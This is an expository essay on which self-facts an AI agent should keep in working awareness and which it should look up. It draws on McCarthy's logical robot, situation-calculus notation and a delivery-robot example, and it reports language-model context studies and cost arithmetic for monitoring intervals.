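# Which facts about itself an artificial agent should keep in working awareness, and which it should look up

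## The design question and the kind of agent it concerns

A robot that works for more than a few minutes has to take account of itself as well as its surroundings. Its battery runs down, its arm may be blocking a doorway, and it may not know a telephone number it will soon need. It can keep some of these facts at hand whenever it reasons and leave others in storage, or unmeasured, until it decides to look. The designer of any artificial agent that can reason with only a limited amount of material at once has to decide which facts belong in each group.

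John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, stated the problem in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995), a review of the physicist Roger Penrose's book *Shadows of the Mind*. Penrose had argued that nobody could build an artificial mind without new physics, and that AI researchers had no idea how to give a program awareness or understanding. McCarthy replied with a short sketch of how to give a program both.

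### How a logical robot works

The sketch concerns a logical robot, a machine that stores everything it knows and believes as sentences in a language of mathematical logic and acts on what it infers from them. McCarthy granted that a machine built purely this way would be inefficient, but assuming one keeps the discussion short. In *Concepts of Logical AI* (2000), he defined "robot" broadly as any computer-controlled system that explores and manipulates an environment larger than itself and continues from one task to the next without resetting, so a program working on the internet would count.

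A robot on wheels is an easier example, though. Suppose one makes deliveries in an office building. Someone in the mail room hands it a parcel to take to Mike's office and tells it to phone Mike when it arrives. The robot's memory holds, say, 50,000 sentences covering the floor plan, the staff directory, its own service history and everything it did last week, but very few of them are relevant to this delivery.

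McCarthy divided such a memory into two parts. The small part, which he called the robot's consciousness, holds the sentences currently available to reasoning. The word "awareness" works as well and has fewer connotations. Main memory holds everything else, and the robot cannot reason with a sentence stored there until that sentence enters awareness. For example, if Mike's room number is only in main memory, the robot cannot plan a route to his door.

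The order now arrives as a sentence in awareness, and the robot reasons from it and the other sentences there. Some of this reasoning is ordinary deduction, and some is nonmonotonic, meaning that the robot may have to withdraw a conclusion when it learns new facts. For example, it may conclude that Mike is in because he is usually in on Tuesdays. Each conclusion goes back into awareness, where it can serve as a premise for the next. Awareness is small, so new sentences push some older ones out into main memory. When the robot concludes that it should do something, it does it. The action may be physical, such as turning its wheels or pointing a camera, or mental (an action on the robot's own mind), such as retrieving Mike's room number from main memory.

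If retrieval is an action, something already in awareness has to give the robot a reason to retrieve, because the robot acts only on what it infers and infers only from what is in awareness. McCarthy left this consequence implicit in the review. A robot whose awareness contains only sentences about parcels and corridors will have no reason to check its battery. If the robot had to decide to retrieve every sentence, it could never make the first decision. Someone therefore has to choose which sentences are put in awareness without the robot retrieving them.

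### Two ways into awareness, and some cases in between

For McCarthy, the key question about awareness in designing these robots was "what kinds of sentences can and should appear in consciousness", whether automatically or as a result of the robot's mental actions. A robot's sensors and language limit which sentences can appear. A robot without a battery gauge gets no sentence about its charge, and one whose language has no term for intentions gets none about what it intends. Whether a possible sentence should appear depends on whether it is useful enough to justify the room and attention it takes up.

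Automatic entry means that a sentence appears because the design puts it there. In McCarthy's example, when someone comes into the room, a sentence about the visitor appears without the robot deciding to check the door. He thought that facts about the surroundings should often come in this way, through built-in observation.

In deliberate observation, the agent decides to look. *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy's 1959 proposal for a program that reasons in sentences, gives a small example. Under one of its rules, when the program wants to be somewhere, it carries out the action *observe(whereamI)*. The delivery robot could use the same rule when it wants to be at Mike's office, because it needs a starting point for the route.

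Many useful designs fall between these two. *Notes on Self-Awareness* (McCarthy, 2004) considers a fact that must be true for some action to succeed, such as the phone line working when the robot wants to phone Mike. While the robot rolls down the corridor, it needs no sentence about the line in awareness. Once it considers making the call, the question of whether the line works enters its awareness. McCarthy described the agent as "subaware" of such a fact, which its own train of thought brings into awareness without the agent asking for it. This seems a good arrangement, since the fact stays out of awareness until it matters and the robot need not remember to look it up. But the link between phoning and the phone line must already exist, either because a designer put it in or because the robot learned it.

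A machine can also use a fact about itself without putting it into a sentence. Eyal Amir, Michael Anderson and Vinay Chaudhri made this distinction in their *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*, which covers a meeting that the US defence research agency held in April 2004. They noted that many systems already monitor their battery level, but that this "self-monitoring" need not produce anything that general reasoning can use. They reserved "explicit self-awareness" for a self-model that the general reasoning system can work with. If a simple circuit stops the delivery robot's motors when the charge gets low, it protects the battery, but the robot cannot infer that it will be late and so has no reason to phone Mike to tell him.

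### What McCarthy wanted a robot to observe about itself

McCarthy used the term "self-observation" for any event or action that yields sentences about the robot's own body or mind. In the review, he listed the kinds of self-observation a robot would need. The table gives his list, with invented examples from the delivery robot.

| What the robot observes | In the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Its body: the positions of its effectors (the parts it acts with) and its relation to the surroundings | The gripper is closed; the door frame is close on the left |
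| Important internal variables, such as the state of its power supply and communication channels | The battery is low; the radio link is up |
| Whether it knows something | Whether it knows Mike's telephone number, or has a way to get it |
| A journal of physical and intellectual events | It tried the east lift at ten o'clock and gave up |
| Its goal structure | It wants to reach the third floor only because of the parcel |
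| Its intentions | It intends to phone Mike on arrival |
| How it came by its beliefs, and why it lacks others | It believes Mike has room 312 because the directory lists it |
| Its whole mental state up to now, as an object | Everything it has thought about this delivery |
| Which goals it can achieve, and what its choices are | It can wait for Mike or leave the parcel at reception |

McCarthy introduced these as examples of required mental actions, but he cannot quite have meant that all of them are deliberate, because his wording for the body and the internal variables includes "noticing", the word he used a few lines earlier for a built-in observation. The list therefore shows well which kinds of sentence a robot needs, but leaves nearly open how each should enter the robot's awareness. It also does not cover timing, although the position of the gripper changes many times a minute and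 the reason for believing that Mike has room 312 may stay the same for a year.

An agent can also have a mental mechanism without observing it. Many programs keep a stack of subgoals and work through it from the top. McCarthy (1997) points out in *Todd Moody's Zombies* that this does not give a program sentences about its goals unless the stack is "observable and not merely obeyable". A delivery robot that could only obey its stack would head for the lift competently, but it would have no sentences about its goals to reason with if someone asked why it was going there.

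### Notation: Holds, Knows and Aware

The later arguments use a few symbols from McCarthy's situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about change. A situation, usually written *s*, is the complete state of the world at an instant. McCarthy remarked that nobody ever knows a whole situation, only facts about it. A fluent is anything whose value can differ from one situation to the next, such as "the battery is low" or the distance to the nearest wall.

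*Holds(f, s)* means that the fluent *f* is true in situation *s*, so *Holds(LowBattery, s)* means that the battery is low in situation *s*. McCarthy often used the shorter form, *LowBattery(s)*, but the longer form makes the condition an object that the robot can refer to. His example in the 2004 notes was hunger. Once *Hungry* is an object, an agent can compare it with *Thirsty* or *Bored*. In the same way, the delivery robot could compare *LowBattery* with *LinkDown* and work out which to deal with first.

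*Knows(a, p, s)* means that agent *a* knows *p* in situation *s*, and *Aware(a, p, s)* means that *p* is in *a*'s awareness in *s*. A robot with Mike's room number in main memory knows the number without being aware of it. (McCarthy was not uniform here. He gave *Aware* three places in one formula and a single place in another, and warned that the operator might need repair. The three-place version is easier to follow.)

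He showed what *Aware* is for with a driver called Pat, who is on the way to work, largely out of habit. Pat is aware of driving to work, aware of needing cigarettes and aware of being about to pass a shop that sells them, and the formula concludes that Pat stops at the shop. A version for the delivery robot would run:

*Aware(Robot, Delivering(Parcel), s) ∧ Aware(Robot, LowBattery, s) ∧ Aware(Robot, AboutToPass(Charger), s) → Occurs(StopAt(Charger), s)*

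If the robot is aware that it is delivering the parcel, that its battery is low and that it is about to pass a charger, then it stops at the charger. It must be aware of all three facts in the same situation. If it recalls the low battery only thirty metres past the charger, it has missed its chance, so a design that eventually brings every fact into awareness may still fail.

The symbols also combine. McCarthy wrote a formula for a machine that knows something about its own future awareness:

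*Knows(Machine, ∀s′ (LowBattery(s′) → Aware(LowBattery(s′))), s)*

This means that the machine knows, in situation *s*, that it will be aware whenever its battery is low. With a "not" in front of the ∀, the formula describes a machine that knows it cannot count on this, perhaps because a sensor has broken. McCarthy thought sentences like "I am aware that I am aware" had little use, but that sentences of the form "if X happens, I will be aware of Y" were quite useful. That seems right, because a robot that can count on such a sentence doesn't need to keep checking for X.

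### From the advice taker to the 2004 notes

The problem is almost as old as the field. In a 1959 paper, McCarthy proposed a program called the advice taker, which would solve problems by drawing conclusions from a list of premises. In his example, someone at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. The solution is to walk to the car and drive, and deriving it takes seventeen premises. McCarthy ruled out running the deduction routine on everything the program knew because that would take too long. Any intelligence the program had would lie in the procedures that chose the premises.

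In his tentative account of the choosing, the sentence *want(at(I, airport))* starts alone on a "main list". An observation routine looks at the main list and records, on another list, that the only statement there has the form of a want. The program combines that observation with a short and nearly permanent list of standing orders, and so looks up whatever it has stored about wanting to be somewhere. It finds the rules about walking and driving, along with the instruction to observe where it is. The earliest design therefore already contained a program that observes its own working memory. It also explained how the first retrieval starts, because the observation routine and the standing orders run without any decision to run them.

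McCarthy admitted that he had no complete answer to how the premises would come together. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, commenting on the paper, was harsher and assigned it to a proposed "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". But near the end of the paper, McCarthy made a guess that has aged well. He suggested that in people the boundary between unconscious and conscious thought falls between rules that we merely obey and rules that we have to use as premises. The circuit that cuts the motors is like a rule that is merely obeyed, while the sentence that the battery is low is used as a premise.

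The 1959 program observed little about itself beyond its lists and its location. McCarthy proposed more in later notes, which he filed under his initials. *If consciousness didn't exist, we'd have to invent it* (JMC, 1985) lists three things that a successful robot would need. It must identify its body as a material object, so that what it knows about objects applies to itself. It must have beliefs about wants, intentions and knowledge, in the same internal language that it uses for describing others. And it must observe its own mental state directly, because otherwise it could not learn from its own experience. In a 1987 message to an AI mailing list, headed *consciousness*, McCarthy added that a program should be able to look back over what it has been thinking about to decide what to think about next. He wrote that AI was not ready for that because some conceptual problems had to be solved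 first.

In the same year as the Penrose review, McCarthy treated the subject at greater length in a lecture, *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995). According to its abstract, a robot needs to know "quite a lot" about its own mind, and no existing program had this kind of consciousness, though some had parts of it. In the abstract of a 2002 revision, McCarthy defined conscious information differently, as information the robot can observe. Read literally, this makes a fact conscious before the robot has observed it, as long as it could. The 1995 review is more useful to a designer because it distinguishes sentences already in awareness from those the robot could fetch.

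In the 2004 notes, dated about two weeks before the DARPA workshop, McCarthy thought that a program that just computes an answer and stops would probably gain nothing from self-awareness, but that one that keeps up an activity over time might. The delivery robot is the second kind. Schubert (2005), in *Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness*, added that whatever an agent knows about itself should be open to the same inference as everything else it knows, a condition that fits McCarthy's design closely. If self-knowledge were kept separate, a robot could have a sentence about its battery and a sentence about Mike waiting, and never combine them.

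### Why not copy people?

This leaves open whether such a robot feels anything. Philosophers use *qualia* for the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to see red, and some hold that no account of behaviour could capture these. McCarthy concluded that if they are right, robots apparently do not need qualia to behave in any of the ways that people do. He also did not think robots need a human emotional structure. The design question is about which sentences are available to reasoning, and it stays the same whatever one believes about feeling.

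It would be natural, even so, to start from what people are aware of and build that. McCarthy did start there. He called human self-awareness, as people observe it in themselves, the best clue available for now. But he did not want to end there, because in his view many aspects of human self-awareness "are bugs". McCarthy gave no list of the bugs. The nearest thing to one is a passage in the 1987 message about human reasoning in general, where he pointed out that people sometimes discover that they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and that evolution has wired particular drives straight to particular actions. He saw no reason to build all of that into a program. (He also warned against hasty decisions about which human features a program can do without, given how little anyone understood about AI.)

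His other reason is that a robot could observe itself far better than a human being can. A program can read any part of its machine's state or memory that the designer makes available to it, whereas people cannot observe the state of their own brains in any detail.

This means equipment hardly limits the designer, at least for facts inside the computer. The problem becomes almost entirely one of deciding which facts the agent should keep in awareness, and that decision gets harder. Full access also doesn't give the agent everything it needs. McCarthy held that a description in terms of basic machine states cannot express what a robot actually knows about its situation. The delivery robot may be able to read the voltage across each battery cell a thousand times a second, but the fact it can use is that the charge will not last to Mike's office and back. No register contains that fact, so some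 process has to derive it from the readings.

### The same choice in language-model agents

Few people now build robots that run on pure logic, but designers face the same choice with language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools. At each step the model can use only the text in its context window, so the window serves as awareness, and the files and databases outside it serve as main memory. *Context windows*, by the AI company Anthropic, likewise describes the window as the model's "working memory". Designers fill it by both of McCarthy's routes. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* explains that its coding agent, Claude Code, starts a session with a file of project instructions in the window, then searches for other files and opens them as needed. In the sample session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*,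 7,850 tokens (short pieces of text) load before the user types a 45-token request. That session also includes something like subawareness, because when the agent opens a file in a certain folder, the rules for that folder load automatically. Some of the design decisions concern facts about the agent itself. Anthropic's software gives several Claude models a count of their remaining tokens after every tool call, but newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5, do not get this automatic count.

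There is evidence that the route matters in practice. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Memorix*, gave coding agents the same rules by different means and counted in how many of four runs the agent obeyed each rule. Claude Code automatically loads a file called CLAUDE.md but not one called AGENTS.md. For three of the nine rules, obedience fell from four runs out of four to none when the researchers changed only the file's name. The rules were still in the project folder, where the agent could have opened them. Automatic loading did not guarantee obedience, since the agent failed to follow one rule about priorities in every run, however the researchers delivered it.

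Leaving the look-up to the agent carries the opposite risk, that it will not look often enough. Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, gave agents a very fast external store and a context window too small for the task. The agents saved up to 17 items in a run, then read the store once and retrieved at most eight. In the basic set-up, every fact that an agent failed to recall was in the store, but the agent had not retrieved it in its single read.

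The comparison between a context window and awareness is loose in places. When the window fills up, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, whereas McCarthy's robot moves old sentences into main memory and can retrieve them word for word. What a language model learned in training can also shape its answers without appearing in the window, while a logical robot's main memory has no effect until the robot retrieves something from it. The comparison holds up better for facts about the agent itself. A model can learn a great deal about batteries in training, but not the current charge of the agent's battery or the promise the agent made ten minutes ago to phone Mike. Those facts have to reach the window through a channel that a designer has provided.

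## What a sentence in awareness costs, and how to choose its way in

An agent can combine only the sentences that are in its awareness at the same time, and each one takes up room and attention for as long as it stays. To choose how a fact should enter awareness, the designer has to compare what the sentence would add with the room and attention it would take up. Neither is easy to measure, but rough estimates are often enough to rule out bad designs.

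### What sentences do together

Pat, the driver in McCarthy's example, can drive to work out of habit, so the sentence about driving does little to help Pat drive. It becomes useful when the sentences about needing cigarettes and passing the shop enter awareness, because stopping there means changing a trip already under way.

This makes it hard to value a sentence by itself. "The battery is low" is very useful to the delivery robot when it is also aware of a charger ahead, and much less useful in a corridor without one. It also makes partial attention less useful than it seems. Suppose each of three sentences is in awareness a fifth of the time, and they come and go independently. All three are then present together only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). A design that brings related sentences in together makes far better use of the same room.

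Noticing a mistake also depends on having two sentences in awareness at once. *Memory, Reason, and Time* (Elgot-Drapkin, Miller and Perlis, 1991) describes a program whose long-term memory could harmlessly hold contradictory beliefs, because the program detected a contradiction only when both beliefs were in its small short-term memory. A delivery robot built this way could store both "the hatch is closed" and "the hatch is open" for hours without detecting that one was wrong.

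### Room, inferences and time

The most direct drawback of adding a sentence to awareness is that the agent has more combinations to consider. A rule like the one about Pat needs three premises. Eight sentences contain 56 possible sets of three, fifty contain 19,600, and the 50,000 in the delivery robot's whole memory contain about 21 trillion. A well-built reasoner uses indexes to avoid trying every set, but it still has to limit what it considers.

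Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues limited it by keeping short-term memory very small, so that the program could draw on a large database without what they called an exponential explosion of inferences. Short-term memory was a queue that, when full, dropped its oldest sentence to admit a new one. In a footnote, they reported that eight sentences was the smallest size that produced effective behaviour across several domains, and that larger sizes gave no advantage. They were surprised at how well this matched the psychological finding that people hold about seven items in short-term memory. But the result came from small hand-built problems and they gave no figures for it, which is too little evidence to treat eight as a design constant.

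In their worked example, they set the queue's size to four and told the program that Tweety is a bird. This brought in the rule that birds fly, and the program concluded that Tweety flies. That conclusion brought in the rule that flying things have wings. When the program concluded that Tweety has wings, "Tweety is a bird" fell out of the queue, which left the conclusion in awareness without the fact it rested on. A robot might lose a sentence that should have stopped it from acting in the same way.

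They dealt with part of this problem by adding another store for sentences that had recently left short-term memory. A sentence there could not lead to new conclusions, but it could still block a faulty one. For example, once the program had learned that Tweety is an ostrich and cannot fly, this record kept it from concluding again that Tweety flies, even after all the sentences about Tweety had left short-term memory. Such a store suits facts whose main use is to rule something out, because they no longer take up short-term memory. The delivery robot could keep "the east lift is out of order" there, where it would only stop the robot from planning a route through that lift.

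Awareness also takes time. Bryson, in *Crude, Cheesy, Second-Rate Consciousness*, describes it as a limited-capacity search for the next action, which animals use mainly when a situation is both uncertain and immediate. Because the search uses specialised resources such as close visual attention, it slows or stops much of what the animal could otherwise be doing. Bryson's evidence includes an experiment in which macaques had learned to choose between pairs of items from an ordered series, and the experimenters then began by mistake to reward one pair at random. Most of the monkeys, which usually hesitated longer over harder pairs, stopped preferring the item they had learned to choose. The elderly monkeys, which answered quickly whatever the pair, kept choosing it to the end of the experiment. In Bryson's view, hesitating gives an animal time to search for alternatives and to learn. Old age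 might explain both the speed and the failure to learn, so the evidence is only suggestive. Still, it is sensible to design an agent to spend time on awareness mainly when it doesn't know what to do next.

### What extra context does to a language model

Extra text in a language model's context can make the model less accurate. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted irrelevant text between the facts and the question in short mathematics, coding and general-knowledge problems. With 30,000 tokens inserted, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems word for word, but its accuracy at answering them fell by 24.2%. Across five models and several tasks, accuracy fell by between 13.9% and 85% even where the models could retrieve everything they needed. Accuracy also fell when blank space replaced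 the irrelevant text, but the size of the drop varied widely between models. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost one percentage point on the general-knowledge test and Claude 3.5 lost nearly 68.

Du and colleagues concluded that length by itself hurts a model's performance. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes this for the simpler task of finding a fact. In each test, Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked for the code. When the rest of the text was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence, the model Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When Liu filled the same space with other statements about secret codes, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

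Nearly all of the damage came from statements that gave the river a different code. In texts of about 2,000 tokens, one such rival cut the probability that the model gave to the right answer to roughly a quarter, and six or more cut it to about 3%. Liu explains this by the way these models distribute attention. The model gives every piece of text a score *s*, and the share of attention that goes to the piece it needs is

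*a\* = e^(s\*) / (e^(s\*) + the sum of e^(s) over all other pieces)*

A thousand irrelevant pieces with low scores only slightly reduce the right statement's share of the total score, but a few near-copies of that statement can halve it. Over 126,473 trials, this share explained between 35% and 58% of the variation in how badly the models did, while length explained at most 8%.

The two results are easier to reconcile than the titles suggest. Du and colleagues mostly tested reasoning, and Liu tested retrieval. Liu also found that blank padding hurt on a reasoning test, lowering one model's score from 59% to 36%. Liu's main objection is to an experiment in which Du and colleagues hid the extra text from the model's attention but left the gap in place. In Liu's retrieval task, hiding the filler lowered the score by 46 percentage points, but leaving it visible did not lower the score at all,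 so the strange gap may cause the damage. Liu's models were small, with at most three billion parameters in the retrieval tests, and the task was artificial.

Liu's finding matters more for facts about the agent itself, because these facts change and the old values can stay in the window. An agent that records its charge every few minutes soon has "the battery is at 80%", "the battery is at 64%" and "the battery is at 35%" in its window. Sentences like these, which give one subject several values, did the most damage. The remedy is to overwrite the old sentence. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues built something similar into step logic, the formal system they developed from their memory program. Beliefs carry over from one reasoning step to the next, with two main exceptions: beliefs that contradict each other and the belief about the current time. A designer could likewise let the belief about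 the current charge expire unless something renews it.

A record of old failures can also lead an agent to give up early or settle for a doubtful answer. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied four large open models on searches that took dozens of steps. As failed attempts built up in their context, the models increasingly gave up or offered answers they were unsure of, long before their context windows were full and even on questions they could answer in other runs. Telling them to continue hardly helped. On the hardest test, GLM-4.7's rate of such endings went from 58.2% to 57.8%. Deleting all but the latest search results worked better, raising that model's average accuracy over three tests from 51.8% to 59.9%, though some of the gain came from searching for longer.

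Shortening an agent's context can also make it perform worse. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly older models on chains of dependent steps, such as keeping several account balances up to date. Shortening the history made performance fall faster as the chains grew longer. Mittal concludes that the decline is caused by the number of steps, not the length of the context. The result probably differs from that of Xia and colleagues because the shortening removed different kinds of information. A search agent can usually do without the pages it has already rejected, while an agent halfway through a calculation needs its earlier results. Search agents can lose needed results too. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes one that had to guess after a summary made at a fixed interval erased four facts it had already verified. But if the agent waits until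 the window is full to summarize, stale and mistaken text will already have influenced it for many steps. A designer therefore needs a rule for when each kind of fact stops being useful.

### Five ways to handle a fact

A designer has five options for any fact about the agent, and all but the last bring the fact into awareness at some point.

| Option | How it works | In the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
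| Always held | The sentence stays in awareness and the design keeps it current | It is carrying a parcel for Mike |
| Threshold alert | A monitor outside awareness watches a value and adds a sentence when the value crosses a limit | The parcel hatch has come open |
| Entry with a related action (subawareness) | When the agent considers an action, the facts that the action depends on come in | Whether the phone line works, once it considers phoning |
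| Deliberate check | The agent decides to look, recall or measure | Whether it has delivered to this office before |
| Lower-level control | A mechanism deals with the matter and produces no sentence | Small corrections to the speed of each wheel |

The few facts that affect almost every decision are worth keeping in awareness all the time. The delivery robot's current task is one of them, because it affects how the robot should respond to a low battery, a blocked corridor or a new order. Each such sentence takes up room at every step, so it should be short, and it should change rarely enough that keeping it current takes little work.

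A threshold alert, such as a low-battery warning, takes up no room in awareness until it goes off, but its limit is hard to set. Cohen, St. Amant and Hart (1992), in *Early Warnings of Plan Failure, False Positives and Envelopes*, measured the trade-off between catching failures and giving false warnings. They simulated 1,139 vehicle trips across Yellowstone National Park, each covering 70 km in a straight line, and 485 of them missed the deadline. Suppose an alert goes off if a vehicle still has at least 60 km to travel when a third of the time has passed. It would have caught 261 of the 485 late trips (54%) and given a false warning on 37 of the 654 trips that arrived on time (just under 6%). A limit that set off fewer warnings reduced both figures, though the false warnings fell faster. Waiting longer before judging generally made the warnings more reliable but left less time to change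 the plan. Whether these rates are acceptable depends on how useful an early warning is and how much is lost by abandoning a plan that would have worked.

Subawareness fits facts that matter to only one or two actions. McCarthy defined it without describing a mechanism, but the memory program of Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues contains one that would do. Its long-term memory consists of associations, each with one or more triggers and a sentence. When sentences in short-term memory match all the triggers, the associated sentence comes in. For the delivery robot, a designer could write the association

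*⟨Considering(Phone(Mike)), Question(Works(PhoneLine))⟩*

so that thinking about the call brings in the question of whether the line works. It is better to bring in the question than a stored answer, because the answer may be out of date. The limitation is that this route depends on the agent considering the right action. A robot that isn't thinking about its hatch will never learn this way that the hatch has come open.

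Automatic, lower-level control suits routine matters that need a quick response. MacLennan (2007), in *Consciousness: Natural and Artificial*, compares it to walking, which people mostly do without attending to it. When a foot gets stuck or the ground gives way, the automatic behaviour breaks down, and the person attends to the leg and the ground and controls the movement deliberately. MacLennan recommends the same arrangement for robots, with deliberate control for unusual conditions and for learning new skills. Deliberate control is flexible because it draws on much more information than automatic control, which uses only what has already proved relevant. Using the extra information also takes more resources, so MacLennan would have a robot use deliberate control selectively.

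Lower-level control should therefore usually be paired with an alert for when it fails. The delivery robot doesn't need a sentence for each correction to its wheels, but it needs one quickly if the corrections stop working because a wheel is caught on a carpet.

### How often to check

The choice between an alert and a deliberate check is often a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an event happens at random, with a small probability *r* at each step, and causes a loss *L* at every step until the agent notices it. The agent checks every *n* steps, and each check causes a loss *q*.

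The checks cost *q/n* per step on average. An event is equally likely to happen anywhere between two checks, so on average it goes unnoticed for about *n/2* steps and costs *Ln/2*. Events happen at a rate of *r* per step, so these losses come to *rLn/2* per step. The total cost per step is

*C(n) = q/n + rLn/2*

Frequent checks make the first term large and rare checks make the second term large. To find the minimum, set the derivative, −*q/n²* + *rL/2*, to zero. This gives

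*n = √(2q/(rL))*

At that interval the two terms are equal and the total is √(2*qrL*).

Suppose the hatch on a delivery robot's parcel compartment comes open with probability *r* = 0.001 per step. While it is open, the parcel may get wet or fall out, and the expected loss is *L* = 5 units per step. To check the hatch, the robot has to stop and turn its camera round, a loss of *q* = 1 unit. The best interval between checks is then √400 = 20 steps. The average loss per step is 1/20 = 0.05 units from checking and another 0.05 from undetected openings, for a total of 0.1.

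The interval doesn't need to be exact. If the robot checks every 10 steps or every 40, the total rises only from 0.1 to 0.125. Because of the square root, a designer who misjudges the event rate by a factor of four gets the interval wrong by a factor of two, which raises the total by the same 25%. On very short trips, the robot shouldn't check at all. Over ten steps, the expected loss from an unnoticed opening is about 0.25 units, and a single look would add four times that.

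Now suppose the designer fits the hatch with a switch that adds a sentence to awareness when the hatch opens. The switch adds a loss of 0.01 units per step while it runs. It also gives 0.01 false alarms per step, and each one adds 1 unit of loss because the robot stops to look. If the switch detects real openings at once, the total loss is about 0.02 units per step, a fifth of the loss from checking. If the switch is loose and rattles, it may give 0.2 false alarms per step, which raises the total to about 0.21. The robot would then do better to ignore the switch and look for itself every 20 steps. The two designs do equally well at about 0.09 false alarms per step.

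An alert that misses events can be just as bad. If the switch misses half of the openings and the robot relies on it completely, each missed opening lasts until the end of the trip, an average of 50 steps on a 100-step trip. The misses then add 0.001 × 0.5 × 5 × 50 = 0.125 per step, and the quiet switch is no longer better than checking.

The formula assumes that the event is equally likely at every step, that a check always gives the right answer, that the robot can fix the problem as soon as it finds it, and that the loss grows steadily with time. These assumptions don't always hold for hatches. If the parcel falls out the moment the hatch opens, most of the loss happens before any check could help, and the designer should improve the latch instead.

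A more serious weakness is that the formula assumes every check happens, although a deliberate check happens only if something in awareness prompts it. Suppose the robot intends to look every 20 steps but forgets half the time, at random. The average delay before it notices an open hatch rises from 10 steps to 30, because the hatch is more likely to open during a long gap between checks than a short one. The total cost rises from 0.1 to 0.175 per step. Real forgetting is probably worse than random, since an agent busy with a blocked corridor may forget every check until it gets past.

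McCarthy's notes point to a remedy. He was unsure what event in a computer program would correspond to Pat's suddenly needing cigarettes. For a program that drives a car, he proposed a higher-level program that observes the driving program and can modify it. A clock interrupt, a signal that interrupts the computer at set times, would start the higher-level program. He thought the hardware had to provide only this interrupt, though he expected the software to need language features that nobody had yet designed. The delivery robot could use a clock more simply, to put the sentence "it is time to check the hatch" into awareness every 20 steps. The reminder comes in automatically, but the robot still decides when to look, so it can put off the check while it is crossing a busy lobby.

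### When the agent can predict when to look

Checking at fixed intervals is the best policy when the agent knows nothing about when the event will happen, but often it knows something. In *Genetic Programming to Learn an Agent's Monitoring Strategy*, Atkin and Cohen (1993) studied a simulated robot that had to get as close as possible to an obstacle without touching it. Its sonar readings grew noisier with distance, and every move and reading used energy. Atkin and Cohen evolved the robot's strategy from 800 random programs of 30 commands each, keeping and recombining the ones that did best for up to 1,000 generations. They did this for five levels of noise and three ranges of distance.

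When the best program used its sonar at all, it nearly always used some form of a strategy called proportional reduction. The robot estimates the remaining distance, moves a fixed fraction of it and measures again, so its readings come closer together as it nears the obstacle. The fraction generally got smaller as noise increased, falling from 0.7 to 0.4 in the clearest cases. Programs that measured at regular intervals also evolved under heavy noise, but they did slightly worse.

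The advantage grows with distance. In Atkin and Cohen's example, a robot that measures every 5 units takes six readings over 32 units. A robot that measures at the start and then each time it has covered half the remaining distance also takes six. If the distance doubles, the first robot needs twice as many readings, while the second needs only one more. People seem to discover the second strategy too. In a study Atkin and Cohen cite, children had to take cupcakes out of an oven on time without an accurate clock. The 14-year-olds used a form of proportional reduction, while the 10-year-olds checked at regular intervals.

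In *Monitoring strategies for embedded agents* (1996), Atkin and Cohen found only a few general strategies, chiefly periodic checking and this kind of interval reduction, and speculated that there are no others. That is a guess from simulations, and evolved programs are not always the best possible. Still, it gives designers a useful first question about any deliberate check, whether the agent can estimate how far off the event is. The delivery robot can't predict when its hatch will come open, so it should look at regular intervals. It can estimate its distance from Mike's office, so it should check its position rarely at first and more often as it gets near.

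In two of the fifteen conditions in the 1993 experiment, both with very noisy sonar, the best program took no readings and steered past one side of the obstacle. One of these programs still had all the commands for proportional reduction except the one that took a reading. When a measurement uses a lot of resources and gives the agent little information, it can be more efficient to choose a course of action that doesn't depend on it.

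## The body and its surroundings

McCarthy's list of self-observations begins with the body and its relation to its surroundings. He wanted built-in observation of the surroundings as well as deliberate looking, and he uses the example of a visitor to explain why.

People come and go regardless of the robot's plans, so a robot that looks for them only when its plan calls for it will miss them. Suppose Mike walks past the delivery robot in the corridor. The robot could hand him the parcel there and skip the rest of the trip, but only if "Mike is here" enters its awareness while "the parcel is for Mike" is already there. Driving down a corridor would not prompt the robot to check for him. Walls and lifts stay where they are, so the robot can look them up when it plans a route.

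### The body as one object among others

A robot also has to connect facts about its body with everything else it knows. If it treats its body as a material object, as McCarthy's 1985 note requires, it can use facts about other objects to reason about its body, and vice versa.

Suppose the delivery robot has this rule, which a designer wrote with furniture in mind:

*Object(x) ∧ Doorway(d) ∧ Width(x, s) > Width(d, s) → ¬FitsThrough(x, d, s)*

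A robot may store the rule that an object wider than a doorway does not fit through it. If the robot also stores the sentence *Object(Robot)*, the rule covers the robot itself. If it also stores that it is 60 cm wide with its arm folded and 95 cm wide with its arm out, it can infer that it must fold the arm before going through a 90 cm doorway. Without *Object(Robot)*, the designer would have to write separate rules for the robot's body about doorways, lifts, ramps and weak floors.

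A robot that skids on a newly polished lobby floor can infer that a loaded trolley may skid there too, and keep its distance. In a 1987 message, McCarthy mentioned inertia, which people expect other objects to have much as their own bodies do. He left open whether programs would need this kind of analogy, since that may depend on what knowledge designers build in and what the program must learn.

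The robot can keep its folded width in main memory rather than in working awareness, because the width is fixed and matters mainly when the robot plans a route. Thinking of a doorway can then bring the width into awareness.

### Why joint readings stay below awareness

In *Consciousness: Drinking from the Firehose of Experience* (2005), the roboticist Benjamin Kuipers points out that a pair of colour cameras alone produces over 440 megabits of data a second, far more than a reasoning system can store or draw inferences from.

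His model of a robot has four parts: the state of the body in the world (*x*), the sensor readings (*z*), the motor commands (*u*), and the symbols the robot reasons with (*m*). The robot can read *z* and set *u* but has only indirect access to *x*, so even a simple statement like "my arm is folded" is an inference from readings and can be wrong.

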